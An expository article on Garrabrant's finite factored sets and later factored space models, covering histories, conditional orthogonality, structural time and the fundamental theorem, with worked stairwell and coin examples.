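# Factored space models and other extensions of finite factored sets

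## From causal graphs to factored sets: the background

A factored space model describes mathematically which variables depend on which others. It represents the possible states of some part of the world as the combined results of several independent choices, and every quantity of interest as a function of those choices. Two quantities that depend on separate choices must be statistically independent. If one quantity depends on only some of the choices that determine another, the first comes before the second in a sense close to causal order.

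Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced finite factored sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). He offered them as an alternative to causal graphs, the usual tool. His version covered only finite sets, but he and a few others have since extended it to infinite sets and continuous variables.

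### Variables, graphs and d-separation

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on which of the possible outcomes occurs. Consider a stairwell with one light and two switches. The light is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down, and a sensor reads the state of the light correctly nine times in ten. The four variables are the downstairs switch D, the upstairs switch U, the light L and the sensor reading S. Suppose people leave D up 20 per cent of the time and U up 40 per cent of the time, each without regard to the other.

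Two variables X and Y are independent if P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) · P(Y = y) for all values x and y. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if the same equation holds within each set of outcomes that share a value of Z. Here D and U are independent, but D and S are not, since the sensor reads "on" 58 per cent of the time when the downstairs switch is up and 42 per cent when it is down. Once the state of the light is known, the position of D makes no difference to the sensor's probabilities. With the light on, for example, the sensor reads "on" 90 per cent of the time whether D is up or down. So D and S are independent given L.

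Conditioning can also create dependence. If we know only that the downstairs switch is up, there is still a 40 per cent chance that the upstairs switch is up. If we also know that the light is on, we can be certain that the upstairs switch is down.

A causal graph represents such a situation with one node per variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence, and the arrows cannot form a cycle. For the stairwell, the arrows are D → L, U → L and L → S. The graph constrains the probabilities through the Markov condition, which requires the probability of any combination of values to be the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Here that product is P(D) · P(U) · P(L given D and U) · P(S given L).

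One can then read off independences from the drawing alone, using a rule called d-separation. It comes from the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to make causal graphs a standard method. A path between two nodes is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. A node on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it, as they do at L on the path from D to U. A set C of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in C, or a collider that is not in C and has nothing downstream of it in C. If C blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them.

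In the stairwell, the only path from D to S runs through L, which is not a collider there, so conditioning on L blocks it. On the path from D to U, L is a collider, so it blocks the path unless we condition on L or on S, which lies downstream of L. For example, when the sensor reads "on", the chance that the upstairs switch is up is about 86 per cent if the downstairs switch is down and about 7 per cent if the downstairs switch is up.

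The rule is sound, meaning that variables it separates are independent in every distribution that meets the Markov condition for the graph, and complete, meaning that any pair it does not separate is dependent in some such distribution. To infer a graph from data, though, a researcher must also assume faithfulness, which means that the graph implies every independence in the data. A graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness is a perfect map of the distribution.

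Faithfulness can fail by coincidence. If people left the upstairs switch up exactly half the time, the light would be on half the time whichever way the downstairs switch pointed, and L would be independent of D despite the arrow between them. A shift from 50 to 51 per cent would destroy that independence. It is reasonable to assume that such coincidences don't occur, and this assumption is called general position.

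Exact functional relationships cause a failure that no such shift repairs. The two switches, D and U, determine the light L, so given both of them L is constant and therefore independent of the sensor S. Suppose some graph over the four variables were a perfect map. d-separation never separates two variables with an arrow between them, so each independence rules out an arrow. S is independent of D given L, of U given L, and of L given D and U together, so S has no arrows at all. The graph then implies that the sensor's reading is independent of the light, which is false. No causal graph over these four variables is therefore a perfect map, whatever the probabilities of the switches.

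### Finite factored sets in outline

Garrabrant objects that Pearl's method of inferring causal direction takes the list of variables as given, even though its conclusions depend heavily on that list. Leaving out L as a badly chosen variable would not answer this objection. In his example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from a wrong division of the case into variables. He would rather start from a bare set of outcomes with probabilities on it and consider every variable that can be defined on that set. Many of those variables are functions of one another, so the problem with the light becomes the normal case. He argues that the early chapters of Pearl's *Causality* lack tools for handling it, at least without data from interventions.

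Garrabrant gave a further motive in Filan's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). An agent chooses by consulting a model of the consequences, and the consequences then follow from the choice. Drawing the model and the consequences as a single node creates a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. Garrabrant wanted to treat the model as a coarse version of what later happens, with its own earlier place in the order. He also said that, in his view, there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content. On that view, if X′ is an exact copy of X, it makes no sense to ask which of the two influences Y, but drawing a causal graph requires choosing one.

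A finite factored set is a finite set of outcomes together with a way of viewing it as a product. Filan illustrates this with the plane, where every pair of an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate picks out exactly one point (the plane is infinite, but the idea carries over). The coordinates are the factors. When outcomes have probabilities, Garrabrant thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness. The stairwell has three factors: the position of D, the position of U, and whether the sensor errs (E). Each has two possible values, so there are eight outcomes. The light and the sensor reading are derived variables, computed from the factors.

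The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which it can be computed. It replaces the arrows of a causal graph as the record of everything the variable depends on. The light has the history {D, U}, and the sensor reading has the history {D, U, E}.

Orthogonality is the counterpart of d-separation. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, as with D and U. For conditional orthogonality, the histories are recalculated for each value of the condition, using a definition that accounts for how the condition can tie factors together. When the light is on, the switches must be in opposite positions, so the history of the downstairs switch grows to {D, U}, while that of the sensor reading shrinks to {E}. These histories do not overlap, so D and S are orthogonal given L. Given both switches, the light is constant and its history is empty. L and S are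 therefore orthogonal given D and U, so the factored set captures the independence that no graph could represent.

In this theory, X comes before Y in time if the history of X is contained in the history of Y. The downstairs switch comes before the light, and the light before the sensor reading. A coarse description of something never comes later than a finer description of the same thing, which is what Garrabrant wanted for the agent's model. He also shows that X comes before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X, so orthogonality alone determines the order. The relation resembles ancestry in a graph, but the theory has no equivalent of a direct parent.

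The result that Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem connects all this to data. Two variables are orthogonal given a third if and only if they are conditionally independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. So when the distribution is in general position, observed independences limit what the histories can be, and the histories determine an order in time.

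The factors are not part of the observations, and a set usually has several factorizations. The four joint positions of the two switches have three factorizations with two factors each: D with U, D with L, and U with L. In the second, the upstairs switch is derived from the downstairs switch and the light. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorizations. Garrabrant also allows for structure that no observation distinguishes. His models consist of a factored set and a function from it to the observable outcomes, and the factored set may be larger than the set of observable outcomes.

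### What the 2021 paper left undone

Garrabrant ended the paper with a long list of further work. He called it much more speculative than the rest of the paper and expected parts of it to be dead ends.

Much of it concerns inferring, from a list of independences and dependences among variables, whether one variable must come before another. He did not know whether any algorithm could always answer this. Checking every model up to some size would be enough only if larger models were proven to add no new possibilities, and he had no such bound. He also had no efficient method. A search through models can show that an order need not hold, and a search through proofs can show that it must, but he did not know whether the proof search would ever be fast. He also suggested that even a distribution with no independences might contain evidence of the order. A model with n two-valued factors has only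 n adjustable probabilities, so if there are more than n + 1 observable outcomes, it cannot produce most distributions over them, and those it can produce carry some information about the model.

The paper treats determinism more fully than abstraction. For finite sets, the fundamental theorem covers variables that are exact functions of others, so Garrabrant could fairly say that the framework has determinism built in. He only sketched an account of abstraction, in a passage he described as "very vague and rough". He proposed that a simple variable Y might count as a good abstraction of a complicated structure X if Y makes X irrelevant to everything an agent cares about.

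Infinite sets were the largest gap. With infinitely many factors, a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it, and then its history is undefined. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem still holds with infinitely many outcomes if the number of factors is finite, but he expected it to fail with infinitely many factors. In his example, infinitely many coins are tossed, and the two questions are whether all of them land heads and whether all of them land tails. Both answers depend on every coin, so the questions should not be orthogonal. But whatever the coins' biases, at least one of the two events has probability zero, which makes it independent of the other. He compared three ways of defining orthogonality in this setting and leaned towards merging the factors into finitely many blocks. Part of the attraction was a possible use in physics, since a theory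 that defines ancestors but not parents might suit continuous time, in which no moment has an immediate predecessor.

The remaining items belong to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Garrabrant proposed, for instance, that an agent observes an event if its choice has no bearing on whether the event happens and, if the event does not happen, no bearing on anything the agent cares about. If a predictor has filled a transparent box according to a forecast of the agent's choice, the agent does not observe the contents in this sense, because the choice has a bearing on them. Garrabrant also hoped to infer a kind of causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns to them, but he met an obstacle that also arises in the stairwell example. If each switch is up exactly half the time, then D, U and L are pairwise independent,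 though any two of them determine the third. No factored set has exactly these independences, because a variable orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the pair. Garrabrant expected such evenly balanced cases to be common among mathematical statements.

### Who took it up

Most of the follow-up appeared first on LessWrong, an online forum with a large readership in AI safety. According to the dates on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, Garrabrant introduced the theory on 23 May 2021 and posted the full version in instalments from June to 31 August. Daniel Filan published his interview in June and two worked examples of conditional orthogonality in early July. On 9 September, a contributor who writes as Diffractor posted "Countably Factored Spaces", the earliest infinite extension.

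The 2022 posts were mostly about understanding and using the finite theory. In March, Chris van Merwijk asked what in the theory corresponds to Pearl's "do" operator, which represents an outside intervention on a causal graph, and Thomas Kehrenberg tried the theory on toy examples. In November, Garrabrant posted "Counterfactability", which took up the item on the 2021 list about when it makes sense to suppose that a variable had taken another value. Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction, "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", followed in December.

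Matthias Georg Mayer did most of the mathematical work after that. He posted a reformulation of the finite theory in July 2023, and that autumn he turned to measurable spaces, the general setting of probability theory, which includes continuous variables. A counterexample appeared on 2 October and a well-defined history three days later. *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* followed in November. It covers any measurable space with finitely many factors, so it addresses the case of Garrabrant's conjecture. Its proof could not follow the finite one because it could use only the axioms of measurable spaces. Mayer later wrote a master's thesis at Bonn. Early in 2024, J Bostock published two posts on how to get from factored sets to Bayes nets, which are the same kind of directed graph as causal graphs.

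Two papers from December 2024 gave the theory its present form. Mayer submitted "A Theory of Structural Independence" on 1 December and revised it in June 2025. It replaces Garrabrant's set of factors with one that can vary between outcomes, which extends the theory to general probability spaces. *Factored space models*, a preprint by Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell, followed on 3 December. Its motivating example is image data, where the available variables are pixels and the causal variables, such as the positions of objects, can be deterministic functions of them. The paper uses random variables instead of Garrabrant's partitions of a set, and the term "structural independence" instead of his "conditional orthogonality".

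Progress on the finite inference problem has been less visible. In an undated LessWrong comment, Mayer wrote that he was writing up the decidability of finite temporal inference and would probably then turn to efficient methods. No post with that title is listed under his name.

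## Building a factored space and computing histories

Building a factored space starts with listing the independent choices and the possible results of each. If there are n choices and Ωᵢ is the set of possible results of the i-th, the factored space is the product Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, which contains every way of picking one result from each set. The sets Ωᵢ are its factors. In the stairwell, the outcome (up, down, correct) means that the downstairs switch is up, the upstairs switch is down and the sensor is correct.

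The background variable Uᵢ maps each outcome to its i-th coordinate. A variable is derived from others if its value is an exact function of theirs, so every variable on Ω is derived from the background variables.

A probability distribution factorizes over Ω if it makes the background variables independent, meaning that the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates. With the earlier figures, (up, down, correct) has probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108. Histories depend on the space and not on these probabilities, so they would stay the same if people started leaving the upstairs switch up more often.

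A factored space model consists of a factored space Ω and a function f from Ω to the possible observations. Some factorizing distribution on Ω must give the observations their true probabilities. Suppose an observer sees only the light and the sensor. Then f maps (up, down, correct) to "light on, sensor on". Adding up the probabilities of the outcomes that f maps to each observation gives 0.396 that both are on, 0.044 that only the light is on, 0.056 that only the sensor reads "on", and 0.504 that both are off. The switches stay in the model as unobserved factors.

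The 2024 preprint on factored space models presents the theory this way. In the 2021 version, Garrabrant started from the whole set of outcomes and used partitions, which sort the outcomes into non-overlapping groups. For example, the downstairs switch is the partition of the eight outcomes into four with the switch up and four with it down. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that picking one group from each partition always leaves exactly one outcome in common. Garrabrant remarked in his LessWrong introduction that one could equally start with the factors and take their product. Mayer did so in his bachelor's thesis, which he presented in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* (2023), and he considers this approach more natural.

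The newer version mostly changes the terminology, replacing partitions with variables. Where Garrabrant writes that one partition is finer than another, in the newer version one variable is a function of another. His common refinement of two partitions becomes a pair of variables. Partitions leave out only the names of the values, so a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit give the same partition even though they are different functions. A variable's history depends only on which outcomes it maps to different values, so both versions give the same histories.

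### Choosing among models

Every distribution over a finite set of observations has at least one model, because one can take the whole set as a single factor. This trivial model is almost useless because all non-constant variables have the same history in it. As a result, no two of them are independent and none comes strictly before another.

Sometimes the observations allow only the trivial factorization unless the model has unobserved structure. The size of a product is the product of the sizes of its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization. For example, the number of heads in two coin tosses has three possible values, and three is prime. The natural model has four outcomes, one for each combination of the coins, and f counts the heads. This model does not fit every distribution over the three values. If the count were 0 half the time and 2 half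 the time, the coins would always match each other even though each landed heads half the time, which is impossible if they are independent.

More often there are too many models, and those that fit the same data can disagree about the order of events.

In the stairwell model, the light comes before the sensor reading. A second model gives the same probabilities for the four combinations of light and sensor reading, but in it the sensor reading comes before the light. The sensor reading is itself a factor in this model, with probability 0.452 of "on". Another factor determines whether the light is on when the sensor reads "on" (a chance of about 88 per cent), and a third determines whether it is on when the sensor reads "off" (about 8 per cent).

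General position counts against the second model. In the data, the sensor errs 10 per cent of the time whether the light is on or off, and the second model reproduces this only if its three probabilities have exactly the right values. If the two error rates differed, this argument would not apply, and the modeller would need another reason to prefer one set of factors, such as knowledge of how the sensor works.

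### Why conditioning complicates the history

When there is no condition, a set J of factors generates X if the values of those factors determine the value of X. The history of X, written H(X), is the smallest set that generates X. There is a single smallest set because if J and K both generate X, the factors they have in common also generate X.

To see why, suppose two outcomes s and t agree on every factor that J and K share. We can build a third outcome that copies s on the factors in J and t on all the others. This outcome agrees with s on J, so it has the same value of X as s. It also agrees with t on K, so it has the same value of X as t. Hence s and t have the same value of X, which means the shared factors determine X. Garrabrant calls the function that builds the third outcome the chimera function.

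The argument works only if the hybrid outcome exists, which is always true in a full product but may fail under a condition. Suppose two coins are known to match, so that the only possible outcomes are HH and TT. The condition excludes their hybrid, HT. Either coin fixes the value of U₁, so {1} and {2} are both sufficient. They have no factor in common, so there is no smallest sufficient set. If we chose {1} as the history of U₁ and {2} as the history of U₂, the histories would be disjoint, and we would wrongly conclude that the coins are independent.

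A smallest sufficient set can also exist and still give the wrong answer. Suppose we know only that the coins did not both land heads, so the possible outcomes are HT, TH and TT. Now the second coin does not always reveal the first, so {1} is the smallest set that fixes U₁, and likewise {2} for U₂. These sets are disjoint, but the coins are dependent. If the first landed heads, the second must have landed tails, but if the first landed tails, a fair second coin is equally likely to be heads or tails.

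The remedy is to admit only sets of factors that the condition does not tie to the others. Let C be the set of outcomes that meet the condition. Write C_J for the combinations of values that the factors in J take within C, and C_rest for the combinations that the remaining factors take. Then J disintegrates C if

C = C_J × C_rest,

so that every combination in C_J can occur with every combination in C_rest. When the coins match, each coin can still land either way, so C₁ × C₂ has four elements. C has only two, so {1} does not disintegrate C. Only the empty set and {1, 2} do.

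A set of factors J generates X given C if J disintegrates C and the values of the factors in J fix X within C. The history of X given C, written H(X | C), is the smallest such set. Both coins have the history {1, 2} given that they match, and also given that they did not both land heads. Without a condition, C is the whole of Ω and every set of factors disintegrates it, so the definition reduces to the simpler one.

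Without a condition, a set of factors that generates X still generates X after we add more factors to it. With a condition, this can fail. For example, suppose we have three coins and condition on the first two matching. Then {3} generates U₃, but {1, 3} does not, because it includes the first coin but not the second.

### Finding the history block by block

Trying every set of factors separately for every variable would be slow, but we can avoid this because the sets that disintegrate C are closed under complement, intersection and union. If J disintegrates C, so does its complement, because the equation is the same with the two parts swapped. If J and K disintegrate C, so does their intersection, because we can build the necessary hybrid in two steps, first along K and then along J, without leaving C. Closure under union follows from these two properties.

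Each factor therefore belongs to a smallest set that disintegrates C. Any two of these smallest sets are either identical or disjoint, since an overlap would be a smaller disintegrating set. They divide the factors into blocks, as Garrabrant proved for the 2021 version. C can create dependencies between factors in the same block, but not between factors in different blocks. The sets that disintegrate C are exactly the unions of blocks, so the history of X given C is the union of the blocks on which X still depends.

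This gives a procedure for finding H(X | C):

1. List the outcomes in C.
2. For each way of splitting the factors into two groups, count the combinations of values that each group takes within C, and multiply the two counts. If the product equals the number of outcomes in C, both groups disintegrate C. The smallest non-empty sets that pass are the blocks. If no split passes, all the factors form one block.
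3. For each block, check whether X can change when the values in that block change and those in the other blocks do not.
4. Take the union of the blocks for which it can.

Counting is enough in the second step because C is always a subset of C_J × C_rest, so the two sets are equal when they have the same size. With n factors there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits to check, which is 3 for three factors and 511 for ten.

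Three coins U₁, U₂ and U₃ each have the value 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and S now stands for the sum U₁ + U₂. If S = 1, the four possible outcomes are (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). Splitting off the first coin gives 2 combinations for that coin and 4 for the other two. Their product is 8 rather than 4, so this split fails, and splitting off the second coin fails in the same way. Splitting off the third gives 2 × 2 = 4, which passes, so the blocks are {1, 2} and {3}. U₁ changes when the first block goes from (0,1) to (1,0) and does not depend on the third coin, so its history given S = 1 is {1, 2}.

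If S = 2, the only outcomes are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). All three splits pass, so each coin is a block of its own. But U₁ is always 1, so it depends on none of the blocks and its history is empty.

The table gives the histories of five variables, including two further sums, W = U₂ + U₃ and N = U₁ + U₂ + U₃.

| Variable | No condition | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | {1} | empty | {1, 2} | empty |
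| U₃ | {3} | {3} | {3} | {3} |
| S | {1, 2} | empty | empty | empty |
| W | {2, 3} | {3} | {1, 2, 3} | {3} |
| N | {1, 2, 3} | {3} | {3} | {3} |

Structural independence given S requires disjoint histories for every value of S, so checking only some values can give the wrong answer. U₁ and U₂ both have empty histories when S is 0 or 2, so their histories are disjoint for those values. But when S = 1 they both have the history {1, 2}, so they are not structurally independent given S.

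Merging the histories for different values into one set causes the opposite error. Suppose the third coin decides which of the first two goes to Ann and which to Ben. Given either value of the third coin, Ann's result depends on one of the first two coins and Ben's on the other, so their histories are disjoint. If we took the union over both values, each person would have the history {1, 2}, and we would wrongly report a dependence.

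The blocks also have an algebraic form. Write hᵢ and tᵢ for heads and tails on coin i, represent each outcome in C by the product of its three symbols, and add the products up. For S = 1 the sum is

t₁h₂t₃ + t₁h₂h₃ + h₁t₂t₃ + h₁t₂h₃ = (t₁h₂ + h₁t₂)(t₃ + h₃).

The first bracket contains the symbols for coins 1 and 2, and the second contains those for coin 3. Garrabrant proved that the irreducible factors of this polynomial always match the blocks. Software that factors polynomials can therefore find the blocks, provided that hᵢ and tᵢ remain separate symbols. If we replaced t₃ with 1 − h₃, the second bracket would equal 1 and the third coin would disappear from the polynomial.

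One can also treat C as a new factored space in which each block is a single factor. The conditional history is then an ordinary history in the new space, with each block replaced by the factors it contains. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* likewise defines conditional histories through a space induced on the condition, which shortens some of the proofs.

### Comparing variables by structural time

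X is before Y in structural time if H(X) ⊆ H(Y), and strictly before Y if the histories also differ. In the first column of the table, U₁ is strictly before S, and S is strictly before N. U₃ is before W and N, but neither before nor after S. S and W are not ordered either, because each depends on a coin the other does not.

If X is a function of Y, then X is before Y, but X can be before Y without being a function of it. For example, U₁ is before S, but S = 1 does not determine the first coin. Two variables can also have the same history even if neither determines the other. "Both of the first two coins landed heads" and "the first two coins differ" both have the history {1, 2}, so each is before the other.

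The definition extends to a condition C by comparing H(X | C) with H(Y | C). For instance, given S = 1, U₃ is strictly before W. One could also compare a history given S = 1 with one given S = 2, but Garrabrant considers it unclear whether the resulting order means anything.

One can fairly doubt that this order deserves the name "time", since its definition does not refer to clocks or change. The order depends only on which independent choices each variable depends on, so a delay that adds no new randomness does not affect it. Suppose someone writes down the result of a coin toss and a reader finds the note a century later. The recorded result has the same history as the toss, so the two are simultaneous in structural time.

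Garrabrant justifies the name with his lemma that X is before Y exactly when every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. One direction is immediate, because if H(X) lies inside H(Y), any history disjoint from H(Y) is also disjoint from H(X). For the other direction, suppose some factor i is in H(X) but not in H(Y). Then the background variable Uᵢ is structurally independent of Y but not of X, so the condition fails.

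With the three coins, only functions of U₃ are independent of S, and all of them are also independent of U₁, so U₁ is before S. The second coin is independent of U₁ but not of S, so S is not before U₁. This fits one ordinary idea of time, in which a later event can depend on everything an earlier one depended on, and more. Garrabrant considers this reading of time "natural" and thinks it holds beyond his own framework. He also observes that the history of X is exactly the set of factors before X, though he admits that defining history this way would be circular.

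By the lemma, any two models with the same structural independences among the same variables must have the same order, so the order is not just a by-product of how histories are defined. The lemma does not show that the order agrees with clock time. It covers every variable on Ω, including those that nobody observes. Suppose an observer of the three coins sees only S and W. No function of S and W, apart from constants, is structurally independent of either one. If we applied the lemma's test to those functions alone, it would place S and W each before the other, although neither history contains the other.

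## Testing independence: the soundness and completeness theorem

Two variables X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint for every value of Z. Garrabrant and colleagues restate the 2021 fundamental theorem in these terms and prove it in a new way. On a finite factored space, X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every factorizing distribution. The theorem replaces a check over infinitely many distributions with a finite comparison of histories.

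If P(x, z) stands for the probability that X = x and Z = z, conditional independence means that

P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z)

for all values x, y and z. When P(z) = 0, both sides are zero, so values of Z that a distribution rules out cause no trouble.

Soundness means that disjoint histories guarantee this equation. Completeness means that if the histories overlap for even one value of Z, some factorizing distribution makes X and Y dependent given Z.

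### Why disjoint histories guarantee independence

The proof of soundness takes only a few lines. Let C be the set of outcomes with Z = z, and let J be the history of X given C. By the definition of a history, J disintegrates C, so C = C_J × C_rest. In a factorizing distribution, the probability of an outcome is the probability of its values on J times the probability of its values on the remaining factors. If a is any combination in C_J and b any combination in C_rest, then

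P(a, b | C) = [P(a) / P(C_J)] · [P(b) / P(C_rest)].

The factors in J therefore remain independent of the others given C. Within C, the factors in J determine X, and the remaining factors determine Y because the history of Y has no factor in J. Functions of independent quantities are independent, so X and Y are independent given C.

When the stairwell light is on, the two switches determine the position of D, and the sensor's error determines the sensor's reading. The downstairs switch is up with probability 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 per cent, and the sensor reads "on" with probability 90 per cent. Both happen with probability 0.108 / 0.44, or about 24.5 per cent, which is the product of those two probabilities.

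The argument relies on C being a product, and Mayer (2025) explains in *A Theory of Structural Independence* why no weaker requirement is enough. Suppose that every outcome has positive probability and that the factors in J are independent of the others given C. Then any combination in C_J occurs together with any combination in C_rest with positive probability, so C must contain every such pair. Disintegration is therefore exactly the condition under which the two groups of factors stay independent.

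### Completeness by averaging

For the other half, suppose that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every factorizing distribution. For any values x, y and z, let A be the event X = x, B the event Y = y, and C the event Z = z. Garrabrant and colleagues compare two factorizing distributions, P and Q, that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor i. We can assume that both give every outcome a positive probability, so that all the conditional probabilities exist.

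Any weighted average of P and Q also factorizes, because it averages the probabilities of factor i and leaves the other factors unchanged. The average would not factorize if P and Q differed in several factors. For example, if two coins always land heads under P and always land tails under Q, they always match under the average, so they are no longer independent.

Let M be the average that weights P and Q in proportion to 1/P(C) and 1/Q(C). With these weights, M(A | C) is exactly halfway between P(A | C) and Q(A | C), and the same is true for B and for the event that both A and B occur. By assumption, A and B are independent given C under all three distributions. Write a and b for their conditional probabilities under P, and a′ and b′ for those under Q. Then

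½(ab + a′b′) = ½(a + a′) · ½(b + b′).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (a − a′)(b − b′) = 0, or in full

(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0.

So changing factor i from P to Q can alter the conditional probability of A or of B, but not both.

This leaves open whether one change to factor i could alter A and a different change to factor i could alter B. Suppose that going from P to Q alters A, and going from P′ to Q′ alters B, where P′ and Q′ also differ only in factor i. We can move P to P′ and Q to Q′ together, with the probabilities of every factor following straight lines, so that the two moving distributions always differ only in factor i. The difference they make to A, multiplied by a positive denominator, is a polynomial in the distance travelled. It is non-zero at the start, so it is zero at only finitely many points. The same holds for the difference they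 make to B, which is non-zero at the end. Both differences are therefore non-zero at some point along the way, which contradicts the equation. Hence factor i cannot matter to both A and B given C.

We still have to show that every factor in the history of A matters to A in this sense. Let J be the set of factors that matter to A given C, and K the set of those that do not.

1. Move almost all the probability in the K factors onto one combination of values that occurs in C. The probability of A given C stays the same, since none of these factors matters to A. In the limit, it becomes the probability of A given C and that combination. So A is independent of the K factors given C.
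2. The averaging argument therefore applies to A and any event about the K factors. Every factor in J matters to A, so it cannot matter to the K factors. Repeating the first step with the roles exchanged shows that the J factors and the K factors are independent given C. By Mayer's observation, J disintegrates C.
3. Now move almost all the probability in the J factors onto one combination. The probability of A given C still does not depend on how the K factors are distributed. This is possible only if A occurs for every combination of the K factors or for none, so the J factors determine whether A occurs.

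J thus disintegrates C and determines A, so the history of A given C lies inside J. The history of X given C is the union of the histories of the events X = x given C, over all values x. If a factor were in the histories of both X and Y given C, it would be in the histories of some event A of the form X = x and some event B of the form Y = y, which we have just ruled out.

### The 2021 proof by factoring polynomials

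Garrabrant originally proved completeness with the polynomials that identify the blocks, which add up one product of symbols for each outcome. Write poly(x, z) for the polynomial of the event that X = x and Z = z, and so on. Garrabrant showed that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when

poly(x, y, z) · poly(z) = poly(x, z) · poly(y, z)

for all values. This is the equation for conditional independence with symbols in place of probabilities.

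If the equation for probabilities holds in every factorizing distribution, the two sides of the polynomial equation agree for all positive values of the symbols, because we can rescale any such values to add up to 1 within each factor, and this multiplies both sides by the same amount. The two sides are therefore the same polynomial, so poly(z) divides poly(x, z) · poly(y, z).

Now suppose the histories of X and Y given z share a factor. The block that contains this factor corresponds to an irreducible factor of poly(z). An irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of its terms, so this factor of poly(z) divides poly(x, z) for every x or poly(y, z) for every y. In the first case X does not depend on the block given z, and in the second Y does not, so the block cannot be in both histories.

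In the earlier example with three coins, if z is the event that exactly one of the first two coins landed heads, then poly(z) is (t₁h₂ + h₁t₂)(t₃ + h₃). Given z, the events that the first and third coins landed heads have polynomials h₁t₂(t₃ + h₃) and (t₁h₂ + h₁t₂)h₃. Dividing their product by poly(z) gives h₁t₂h₃, the polynomial of both events together, as the equation requires. For the first two coins, the polynomials are h₁t₂(t₃ + h₃) and t₁h₂(t₃ + h₃). Their product is not divisible by poly(z) because it lacks the factor t₁h₂ + h₁t₂, so these coins are not structurally independent given z.

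The main step of the polynomial proof is also a test that a computer algebra program can run, but the proof depends on the unique factorization of ordinary polynomials. In *Countably Factored Spaces*, Diffractor proved soundness for countably many factors but could not prove completeness, because the polynomials become uncountable sums of infinitely long products and lose the properties that the proof needs. Diffractor suspected that completeness would require a different kind of proof. Averaging two distributions that differ in one factor does not require this algebra, and Mayer's proof for general probability spaces likewise depends on which factors are irrelevant to a variable given the condition.

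### From one distribution to the structure

The theorem concerns all factorizing distributions, but data come from only one, which can have independences that the structure does not imply.

Let V be the exclusive or (XOR) of two coins U₁ and U₂, again with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. V is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, so it depends on them as the stairwell light depends on its switches. Here too, U₁ and V are independent whenever the second coin is fair, although their histories overlap. Suppose the first coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Then U₁ and V are both 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This equals the product of their separate probabilities, since V alone is 1 with probability 0.5. The same holds for any other bias in the first coin.

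A slight bias in the second coin makes U₁ and V dependent. If that coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, V is 1 with probability 0.51 when the first coin lands tails and 0.49 when it lands heads. With the first coin still at 70 per cent, U₁ and V are both 1 with probability 0.343, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.7 × 0.496 = 0.3472. Garrabrant and colleagues also use this example but mistakenly put the bias on the first coin, which would leave U₁ and V independent.

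In general, if the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second with probability r, then

P(U₁ = 1 and V = 1) − P(U₁ = 1) · P(V = 1) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r).

This is zero only if p is 0 or 1, or r is ½. The pairs (p, r) form a square, and the distributions that make U₁ and V independent lie on two of its edges and one line across the middle. Together these lines have no area, so they contain no disc, however small.

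Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is always so, and call the result strong completeness. If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z throughout some open set of factorizing distributions, they are structurally independent given Z. A set is open here if, for each distribution it contains, it also contains all factorizing distributions whose probabilities are close enough. The difference between the two sides of the equation for conditional independence is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors, and a polynomial that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere. X and Y are therefore conditionally independent given Z in every factorizing distribution, which by completeness implies that they are structurally independent given Z.

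If X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, the factorizing distributions that still make them independent given Z have zero volume, like the lines in the square. On a finite space, this is true for all variables at once, because there are finitely many ways to choose X, Y and Z, up to the names of their values, and finitely many sets of zero volume have zero volume in total. For example, a set of eight outcomes has 4,140 partitions, which gives about 71 billion choices. Every factorizing distribution outside these sets has exactly the independences that the factored space implies, so the space is a perfect map for every variable on it. Structural independence can therefore be tested quickly by choosing the probabilities of the factors at random and checking the equation with exact arithmetic. If the variables are structurally independent, the equation must hold, and otherwise it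 almost surely fails.

Causal graphs have similar guarantees. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses the same fact about polynomials to show that unfaithful discrete distributions have zero volume among those that a graph allows. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) also covers distributions that a finite list of parameters can't describe, for which there is no obvious way to measure volume. It proves that the faithful distributions are open and dense among those that meet the Markov condition, so every such distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful one remains faithful after a small enough change.

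These results make general position a reasonable assumption when nothing has singled out special probabilities. If someone chose the probabilities of the factors at random from a continuous range, an exact independence would be structural with probability 1. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* explains how the fundamental theorem justifies inferring structural independence from observed independence. By soundness, a dependence in a factorizing distribution always means that the histories overlap, even if the distribution is not in general position.

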